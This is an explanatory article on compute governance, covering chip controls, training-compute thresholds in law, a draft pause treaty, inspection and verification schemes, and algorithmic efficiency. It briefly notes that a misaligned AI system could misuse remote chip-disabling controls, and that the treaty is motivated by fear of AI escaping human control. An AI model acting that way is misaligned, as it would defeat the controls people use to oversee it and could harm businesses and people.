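# Compute governance research on enforcing an AI training pause as algorithms become more efficient

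## How limits on computing power could enforce a pause

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through control over computing power. Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips wired together in large data centres, so a government that can find those chips, count them and decide who may use them has some control over which models are built. Current laws make limited use of this control, imposing reporting and testing duties on developers that train a model with enough computing power. The strictest use would be a training pause, a temporary ban on training runs above a set amount of computing power. Most researchers who study compute governance do not advocate a pause. A smaller group does, including several people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and some of that group have drafted a treaty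 for one.

To enforce a pause, an authority needs something it can count and withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data and algorithms are information, so once they are published, anyone can easily copy them, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A trained model is also hard to withhold, because its weights (the numbers it learns in training) are a file that can be copied. Compute is easier to withhold because chips are physical objects, and capacity that one actor is using is unavailable to everyone else.

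### What a rule on compute would count

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, warn against confusing it with FLOPS, operations per second, which measures how fast hardware runs. The two are linked by simple multiplication:

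*training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in actual use × seconds of running time*

An inspector who knows how many AI chips a site holds can work out the largest training run the site could finish in a year. "AI chip" here means a high-end data-centre chip built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100, and excludes the graphics cards in home computers.

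Training sets a model's weights. Inference is running the trained model, and each copy needs far less hardware. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster of a few chips to run. A rule on training therefore has to cover a modest number of very large sites, rather than the great many small ones that could run inference. Barnett adds that once a dangerous model exists, its owner could delete every copy and still be unable to prove the deletion to a rival state, which is another reason to act before training.

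The usual instrument is a training compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a training run must be reported or is prohibited. FLOP serve as a proxy for the finished model's capabilities, which regulators care about but nobody can reliably predict before training. The proxy is imperfect because algorithmic efficiency, the performance a training method gets from a given amount of compute, keeps rising, so a fixed threshold permits more capable models over time.

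### Why chips are easier to govern than code

Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of compute, the first of which is that it is detectable. Large training runs need thousands of chips in buildings with heavy cooling and power supplies. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. They concede that a state could hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what its chips are doing, particularly since most data centres run AI alongside ordinary computing.

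Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Most users rent chips from cloud companies, which can cut off a customer. Quantifiability means that inspectors can count chips and that each model of chip has a measurable speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Talent, the human input to AI, cannot be restricted or measured in comparable ways.

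The fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, strengthens the other three. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds them. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. New suppliers cannot appear quickly, because the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The authors acknowledge that this concentration could change. Of the inputs they compare, they rate only compute "high" on all four properties, and they rate algorithms "low" for both detectability and excludability.

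### Tools for slowing or stopping training

Sastry and colleagues consider several aims for control of compute, including pausing AI, speeding it up and spreading access to it. They report that others have argued for a pause because developers cannot protect their models from theft, safety research lags behind, and society is unprepared for the change. They describe the opportunity costs of a pause as extremely high.

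The bluntest tool is a quota on how many AI chips manufacturers may produce each year. It would cap the compute available for AI and slow its growth. It would also raise prices, which would be hardest on buyers who already struggle to afford chips, and it would probably cut chipmakers' profits and earn their lasting opposition. Chipmakers would invest less in new factories, which take years to build, so a government that later lifted the quota might wait years for more chips. A quota also wouldn't let the government control who gets the chips, except that high prices would drive some buyers away.

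A "compute reserve" would meet some of these objections. A government, or several together, would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price, then resell them or rent out time on them at a pace it chose. Chipmakers would still have a reason to build factories, and the reserve could refuse large orders from buyers it had not vetted. In one example, the reserve's managers review the evidence every six months. If they judge that AI is advancing somewhat too fast for society to adapt, buyers receive half of what they ordered in the previous period, and the reserve keeps the other half for at least another six months. Stored chips could meanwhile earn money from graphics rendering or low-risk AI projects. Oil reserves and central banks are cited as institutions that already manage the flow of something important.

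The drawbacks are serious. Governments would need a lot of money upfront, and the stock would lose value as newer chips came out. The extra demand would probably raise the price of compute. The officials in charge would also hold a power over an entire technical field that societies rarely grant anyone, and the authors leave open whether to grant it.

The paper acknowledges that a reserve would also slow progress without reversing it. Total compute would keep growing, and chips already sold would stay with their owners. Algorithms and data would keep improving, and a reserve would affect them "indirectly" at most. That effect would presumably come from limiting experiments, since the paper notes elsewhere that researchers find better algorithms partly by trying many designs and scaling up what works, which takes compute.

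Controls built into chips could restrict particular uses without reducing the general supply. One design would let a chip exchange data at full speed with a fixed set of approved chips and only very slowly with anything else. Owners could then use small groups of chips freely but could not efficiently join them into the huge clusters that frontier training requires. Nobody has settled how low the speed limit outside the approved set should be, and a badly chosen limit would hamper harmless work that also needs many connected chips.

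Remote disabling would rely on a digital licence certificate, which a small secure processor on the chip would hold and a regulator would renew periodically. If the certificate lapsed, the chip would slow down or stop. Sastry and colleagues think this may be warranted only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high, because a hacker or a misaligned AI system might also use the mechanism to disable chips. Businesses could lose large sums, and in some settings people could get hurt. The authority that controls the mechanism could also abuse it, and users' privacy would be at risk.

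Under multiparty control, a large training run cannot start without cryptographic signatures from several parties, such as a regulator, an independent auditor and an international body. The idea is modelled on the permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon that opens only when more than one authorised person acts. It stops a single developer from taking a risk on everyone's behalf. But it also gives each signatory a veto, and researchers point to other vetoes that have blocked useful projects, including some that would have served the purpose the vetoes were created for. Signatories would also need details of the run to judge it, and those details may be trade secrets.

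Sastry and colleagues call all these chip-level mechanisms highly speculative and offer them as directions for research rather than policy prescriptions. The nineteen authors, who came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a number of universities, say they disagree widely about which of the mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. Although the paper is good evidence that compute can be used to influence AI development, it is no evidence that its authors want a pause.

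### A full pause regime

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want this pause because they believe such AI would probably escape human control if built with present methods.

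The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code, data and compute estimate before starting, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models, many of which took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to create. Exceptions are possible for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

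To enforce the limit, each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors can monitor its use. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them. The figure of 16 comes from the multiplication above. At low numerical precision and half of peak speed, 16 H100s deliver about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. An unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore reach the lowest threshold, 10²² FLOP, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no hobbyists.

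A low chip limit is harder to enforce because small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence services could easily locate sites with 100,000 chips and could probably locate sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They still insist on tracing chips already sold, which the compute reserve would leave alone, because they argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's stock.

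The draft treaty would track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them. Members would normally refuse to supply chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside the treaty. The coalition could also cap annual production so that no member could stockpile enough chips to advance quickly after withdrawing. Sastry and colleagues propose the same kind of quota for a different purpose. The draft also includes remote deactivation and limits on chip-to-chip bandwidth as optional aids to inspection. It would restrict research into better algorithms too, which none of the tools above controls directly.

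Barnett, a co-author of the draft, condensed it in August 2026 into six elements:

- a prohibited training size
- consolidation of larger clusters in monitored data centres
- hardware monitoring that also guards against tampering
- tracking of chip production
- restrictions on research that would undermine the regime
- domestic enforcement with international verification

His paper examines only whether governments could still impose such a regime if they later wanted to, not whether they should. He observes that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same machinery as halting it, so governments with milder aims also have reason to keep that machinery within reach. Running existing models would remain legal, on the assumption that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. If any were, small clusters would need monitoring too.

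Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a similar pause, with compute limits built into chips, a global chip registry and controls on production. They acknowledge that the political will and mature technology for this do not yet exist. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the will is missing. They say their own plan would sacrifice benefits from AI, end the American lead and create some risk that governments would use the monitoring for authoritarian purposes.

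### Current law attaches duties to training

Lawmakers already use compute thresholds, for a much lighter purpose. The draft treaty's limit stands beside them here for comparison.

| Rule | Threshold | Effect above it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and safety duties | In force since January 2026 |
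| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and safety duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition | Proposal |

In the European Union, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission's powers include restricting access to the EU market and fining a company up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Restricting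 access is the closest these laws come to a prohibition, and it applies to offering a model in Europe, not to training it.

The two American state laws set the same threshold, and both count the original training run together with later modifications. Both reserve their heaviest requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The New York act requires a transparency report from every developer it covers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists an exemption for universities doing academic research. Large developers must also publish safety frameworks, and they must report critical incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

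Even these lighter thresholds are hard to keep up to date. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the threshold as under review.

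The draft treaty would have forbidden the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and falls below all three legal thresholds. The gap between the treaty's threshold and the legal ones also affects which clusters a regulator must monitor. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would need two centuries to reach the American threshold, so a regulator enforcing that law can ignore small clusters, but 100 H100s could cross the treaty's threshold in about four months.

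## Detecting a forbidden training run by inspecting chips

A forbidden training run uses the same hardware as a permitted one, so inspectors cannot detect it by counting the chips in a data centre. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system that would let inspectors tell the two apart by examining a random sample of chips. He based it on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not using civilian nuclear equipment to make bombs. The system could support many kinds of rule, from reporting duties to bans, and Shavit does not argue for a pause.

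### How the system would work

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights across many chips, each of which stores and updates one piece during training. Under Shavit's plan, each chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would save a copy of the chip's current piece at random moments, about once every ten days in his examples. The owner would keep the copy, and the chip would keep a hash of it, a short code that practically no other data would produce. If the owner later gave inspectors a different piece, the hash would not match. Saving a copy briefly pauses the chip, and other chips in the run may have to wait for it, so Shavit wants copies saved as rarely as inspectors can tolerate.

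Inspectors cannot tell from a fragment of weights alone how big the model was or how long it was trained. The developer would therefore have to keep what Shavit calls a training transcript for every training run, large or small. This record contains the settings, the training data in order of use, and full copies of the weights at intervals. Training is nearly deterministic, so anyone who repeats the run from an accurate transcript should arrive at the fragment that the chip saved.

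Repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors would repeat only selected stretches. They would start from one saved copy of the weights, apply the recorded data, and check that the result comes close to the next saved copy, since small random differences between machines rule out an exact match. Developers would not want to show anyone their data or weights, so the check would run on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster would output only whether the developer had passed. Once inspectors accept a record as genuine, they can use the cluster to work out the run's total compute and compare it with the limit.

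Inspectors also need to know which chips exist and who owns them. Shavit proposes a registry that tracks each chip by a unique ID from the factory to its final owner. This is feasible because few factories make advanced chips. If chips went missing along the way, the last recorded holder would be responsible.

Inspectors would then pick chips at random from the registry and either visit them or have the owner send them to a neutral site. They would check the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. They need to examine the chips physically because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections, but rarely without leaving physical damage. Inspectors would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

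### How many chips inspectors would have to check

One snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. To find at least one with a chosen probability, inspectors must check this many chips in each monitoring period:

*s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] · (Tₘ/T)*

- *s* is the number of chips that inspectors check per monitoring period
- *p* is the probability of catching the run
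- *H* is the size of the run in FLOP
- *a* is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform per day
- *T* is the length of the run in days
- *C* is the total number of chips from which inspectors draw their sample
- *f* is the average number of snapshots that a chip saves per day
- *Tₘ* is the length of the monitoring period in days, and also the longest acceptable delay between the end of the run and its discovery

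In the formula, *H/(aT)* is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time, and dividing it by *C* gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot during the period is 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ). Multiplying these two chances gives *q*, the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. The chance that all *s* inspections miss is (1 − q)^s, and inspectors need to make enough inspections to bring this down to 1 − *p*. The factor *Tₘ/T* lowers the number of inspections needed for runs that span several periods, because inspectors have several periods in which to catch them.

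When a run uses a small share of all chips, *q* is tiny and the natural logarithm of 1 − *q* is almost exactly −*q*. The formula then reduces to:

*s ≈ −log(1 − p) · aCTₘ / (H(1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))*

The length of the run cancels out, so the number of inspections scales as 1/*H*. A run half as large needs half as many chips, so inspectors must check twice as many chips to have the same chance of finding one used in the run.

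Shavit's worked example is a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP in a world with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors want a 90 percent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. The run needs about 1,270 chips for 30 days, or one chip in 7,900. About 5 percent of those chips will not have saved a snapshot, so inspectors would find evidence on roughly one chip in 8,300. They must check about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this takes 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

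The estimate assumes that chips work at full speed. Real runs are less efficient, so they need more chips and are easier to find than the estimate implies. However, the formula guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice *H* operations, because snapshots from the first *H* operations look the same as those from a legal run. Shavit points out that inspectors could set *H* at half the legal limit, but that would double the number of inspections.

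### What happens as algorithms improve

Shavit acknowledges that better algorithms lower *H* for any given capability and so raise the number of inspections, but he does not quantify the effect. His formula can be used to estimate it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the slow end of the estimates that Barnett cites, and governments keep forbidding the same capability, the 232 inspectors would become about 700 after one year and 2,090 after two, more than seven times the IAEA's number. During the fourth year, the total would pass 10 million inspections, more than one for every chip in the world. These projections are not Shavit's, and they hold the number and speed of chips constant. In practice both are rising, and doubling either one also doubles the inspections.

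He replies that the runs of greatest concern may be those near the frontier, which are likely to remain easy to detect. In a world with 10 million H100s, inspectors would need about 2.4 million checks a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but only about 6,000 to catch one of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He adds that inspectors could gradually adjust the system to look for smaller runs.

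This works well for a rule whose threshold rises with the largest training runs, such as a duty to report them. It helps less with a pause, because the largest legal run stays the same size while the smallest dangerous run, which inspectors have to catch, keeps shrinking as algorithms improve. A strict pause also starts from a low limit. On the assumptions of Shavit's example, 23 inspectors could enforce the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the American state laws, but the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require about 2,290 from the beginning. Governments could afford a few thousand inspectors, but they could not keep tripling the number every year.

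### Limits that Shavit admits

Chipmakers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the security features that the system needs. Governments may be unable to upgrade these chips or even find them. Developers could train on these chips, or less efficiently on ordinary hardware, so inspectors cannot reliably detect runs below a certain size. Shavit expects old chips to matter less as newer ones outperform them, but algorithms are becoming more efficient, which increases what an old chip can do.

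The training record is harder to verify because nobody has a proven method for showing that a record is genuine. Researchers have broken earlier methods for the simpler task of proving who trained a model. Shavit's version has to withstand a forger who knows the true record and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the run. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, and the risk of failing an unknown test might deter cheating, though this would not prove that a record is genuine.

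Firmware also cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone solves this, owners would have to exempt some chips from monitoring, and inspectors could verify only the rest.

In the example, inspectors have up to 30 days after the run ends to detect it, and by then the model already exists. They could catch a run in progress by sampling continuously and looking for a fraction of the forbidden compute, but detecting this smaller amount would again require more inspections.

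The arrangement depends on the inspected party's continuing consent. Shavit counts this as a strength because the system respects national sovereignty, as arms control treaties do. But a government can also end inspections by withdrawing, and other countries then need another way to respond.

Progress in distributed training, which splits a single run across many sites, would make detection even harder and could force governments to monitor smaller clusters.

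### Six layers of verification

A verification system that combines several methods can still work if one of them fails. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to combine them. Based on a review of the research and interviews with 18 experts, it describes six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
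|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity | Hard to secure, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, and inspectors check whether declared work accounts for it | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
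| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect their own evidence | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Shavit's snapshots belong to the first layer, which gives inspectors the clearest view of what a chip has done. Baker and colleagues also consider it the hardest to secure, because the same chip has to run the computation and report on it, and chipmakers have commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technology in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each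 would cost $120 billion.

Taps and sensors avoid some of this, since inspectors could attach them to existing chips and both sides could examine the devices beforehand. But they only infer what a chip is doing, with some margin of error. Baker and colleagues expect them to be most useful in the early years of an agreement. As capabilities need less compute, a small unexplained fraction of a data centre's activity becomes enough for a serious violation.

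The layers that rely on people could start soonest. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. These numbers may fall as AI takes over more engineering work, but people would still build data centres and run the companies.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with confidence, but that determined violators could probably get around the technical layers of verification until research advances considerably. "Large-scale" here means thousands of AI chips running for months. The draft treaty's limit is well below that, so their conclusion does not apply to a pause that strict.

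Baker and colleagues also think that no government could enforce a fixed limit on compute or capability indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while society prepares defences against them. If that took longer than expected, governments could prolong enforcement by restricting chip production and perhaps the most compute-intensive experiments on algorithms, which they call costly. They use a halt to development as one of several example rules and do not recommend it over the others.

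### What exists in 2026

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sold chips with many of the necessary features. Apple uses such features to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Most commercial versions cannot resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. The report recommends first making chips tamper-evident, so that interference leaves a permanent trace, and relying on occasional inspections until stronger protection is ready. It focuses mainly on export controls and treats agreements on training as a later application.

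Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading firms could secure the hardware in 18 months to four years. More than two years later, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms and found that the most ambitious still lacked working prototypes. These include counters built into chips to measure training compute, and Shavit's combination of snapshots and training records, which would reveal what a chip had computed. The parts of Shavit's system closest to use are the chip registry, which needs engineering work but no new science, and physical inspections, which governments could begin now. Governments could also use cloud companies' billing records and electricity meters. Software can already recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests, but Ansari found no systematic test against operators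 who were trying to hide their training.

Even a registry would begin with large gaps. Grunewald and Fist estimated in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The range is wide because they extrapolated from known cases. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they warn that these data are probably unreliable. Even 1 percent of the median figure, or 1,400 chips, could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 83 days if the chips worked together at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100.

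Chip smuggling has given governments and chipmakers a reason to develop location checks, which have advanced faster than any other new mechanism. A server at a known place sends a coded message to a chip and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the delay gives the chip's maximum distance from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious, calling the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and recommending physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It expects location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that policymakers have given too little attention to their shortcomings.

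On 30 November 2026 Nvidia began requiring emerging cloud companies outside the United States to run its location-checking software, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. The software, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. No American law yet requires everyone to use such software. The Chip Security Act, a bill from 2025, would require companies to track advanced chips through inspections, company statements or location signals. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill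 Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them.

Location checks would help inspectors keep a registry accurate, but they do not show what a chip is computing. Barnett describes a cruder last resort in case states never come to trust tools that can show this. Governments could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the chips have no power. This would need no new technology, but the countries involved could no longer use those chips to run existing models.

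## What rising algorithmic efficiency does to a fixed limit

Compute governance researchers accept that a fixed training limit weakens as algorithms improve, but many argue that regulators can still reach the most advanced models because their developers keep buying more compute. Like Shavit's defence of his inspection system, this argument works much better for reporting rules than for a pause.

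### Why better algorithms help leaders as well as followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, express the argument as a small mathematical model:

*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function *f_h* converts money into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function *f_a* converts operations into performance, such as accuracy on a test, and improves as algorithms get better. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

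Improvement in either function has two effects, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less spending, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given amount of spending achieves higher performance. On a graph of performance against spending, both effects are the same shift of the curve, measured leftwards for access and upwards for performance.

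In the paper's illustration, a large company, a smaller company and an individual all want some capability X, and none can reach it at first. As efficiency rises, the large company reaches it first, then the smaller company, and finally the individual. By then the large company has moved well beyond X. The model holds each developer's spending constant, so the large company stays ahead without increasing its budget. Growing budgets are a separate factor that widens the lead. The lead shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, software passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further gains hardly matter.

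Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually be the first to discover dangerous capabilities, and that governments will then have some time to prepare before others can reproduce them. These investors could also use their stronger models for defence, for instance to find software vulnerabilities before others exploit them with weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work in every field. In biotechnology, for example, even a much better model might not find a cure for what a weaker one helped to design.

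Sastry and colleagues, who include Heim, make a similar argument about regulation. Reaching a given capability takes less compute over time, but the frontier keeps needing more, so a rule aimed at the largest training runs continues to cover the most capable models. Such a rule is enough if the danger comes from relative capability, meaning how far a model is ahead of its rivals. But a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon can still do so after better models appear. That danger depends on absolute capability, and it spreads as the access effect puts that capability within reach of more actors.

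### A forecast from 2024

Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, quantified both trends for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He assumed that algorithmic efficiency would keep doubling every 8.4 months, while growth in spending and improvements in chips would gradually slow. In his projection, "effective compute" means the compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with 2022 algorithms.

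| Year | Training compute of a frontier model (FLOP) | Cost of the final training run | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | $220 million | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | $1.2 billion | 3.7 × 10²⁹ |
| 2030 | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | $4.3 billion | 5.3 × 10³¹ |

He also estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. On his assumptions, algorithms contribute a factor of about 140 and cheaper hardware a factor of about five. Only the algorithmic gains weaken a limit counted in FLOP, since cheaper chips do not reduce the number of operations a training run needs. Cheaper chips do make it easier to assemble a cluster that could break the limit.

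Scharre expected wealthy developers to keep their advantage "if they continue to train ever-larger and more compute-intensive models". He expected chip restrictions to delay everyone else by only two or three years. A developer cut off from new chips would at first have to pay over $10 billion to match a 2026 frontier model that cost $1.5 billion, but by 2030 better algorithms would reduce that developer's cost to about $50 million.

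Scharre's compute forecast held up well at first. His figures imply a largest run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10²⁶. A year later Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, while Scharre's forecast implies about 10²⁷ FLOP for 2026. Developers rarely publish these numbers, so larger runs may exist. Costs have also risen a little more slowly than he projected. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data, shows a roughly tenfold increase since GPT-4. Scharre estimated that GPT-4 cost $50 million, so a tenfold increase gives about $500 million, compared with the roughly $680 million his projection implies for 2026.

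A recent statement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is harder to reconcile with the claim that the frontier keeps needing more compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later stages of training, and that many used considerably less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. A reply to the post points out that the statement does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more. Even so, Scharre expected the frontier to pass 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2024, and more than two years later a leading developer was still improving on the state of the art at or below that level.

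### What changes under a pause

Pilz and colleagues discuss pauses in one paragraph. They expect a pause to work only while few developers can reach the dangerous capability, and a long pause to become less effective as the access effect lets more developers reach it. Preventing this might require global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and they think full control might be impossible even then.

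Their equation can be extended to show why, although the extension is an inference from the model and not a result they state. If the law forbids training runs above *F* operations, the best performance a law-abiding developer can get is:

*p = f_a(min(f_h(i), F))*

Once a developer can afford *F*, spending more doesn't improve performance. Every developer with that much money reaches the same level, apart from differences due to algorithms that some keep secret. The leaders therefore lose the advantage that would otherwise let them encounter new dangers first. As *f_a* improves, performance keeps rising both at the limit and for anyone training illegally on a small cluster.

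The leaders would still have the models they trained before the pause, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let them run these models. But their lead would shrink as others caught up, and defence with stronger models depends on the size of that lead. A pause is also meant to keep everyone below an absolute level of capability, so the frontier's usual advance does little to help it.

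How soon this becomes a problem depends on the speed of algorithmic progress, and on whether that progress continues during a pause.

### How fast algorithms are improving

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The low figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. They counted only gains from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, so they missed gains from later stages, such as training models to reason step by step before answering.

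Ho has since raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), his best guess is that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". His earlier study assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms and data at any one time, which he now says is clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that this assumption could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too fast.

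The figure of 60 comes from Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) grouped models released between 2023 and 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, then measured how quickly the compute needed fell. It fell by a factor of 2 to 30,000 a year, depending on the score. The median factor was 16, and an average using his own subjective weights was about 60. His overall estimate is 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

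A few unusual models can distort this method. The 30,000-fold result is for a score first reached by Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less, too soon for better algorithms to plausibly explain the difference. When a commenter objected that Grok 3 and one other compute-heavy model were driving the results, Scher removed both. The average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter accepted this but still thought the estimates were too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks and newer models often use more compute during inference. The commenter agreed, however, that 3 times a year was too low.

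Scher's data also allow a check on Scharre's doubling time for algorithmic efficiency of 8.4 months, which is equivalent to a 2.7-fold gain each year. GPT-4 was the first model in the data to score 20 on the index, in March 2023. Over the next 28 months, the compute needed for that score fell by a factor of 8.6 a year, or about 150 in total. Scharre's rate implies a tenfold drop over the same period.

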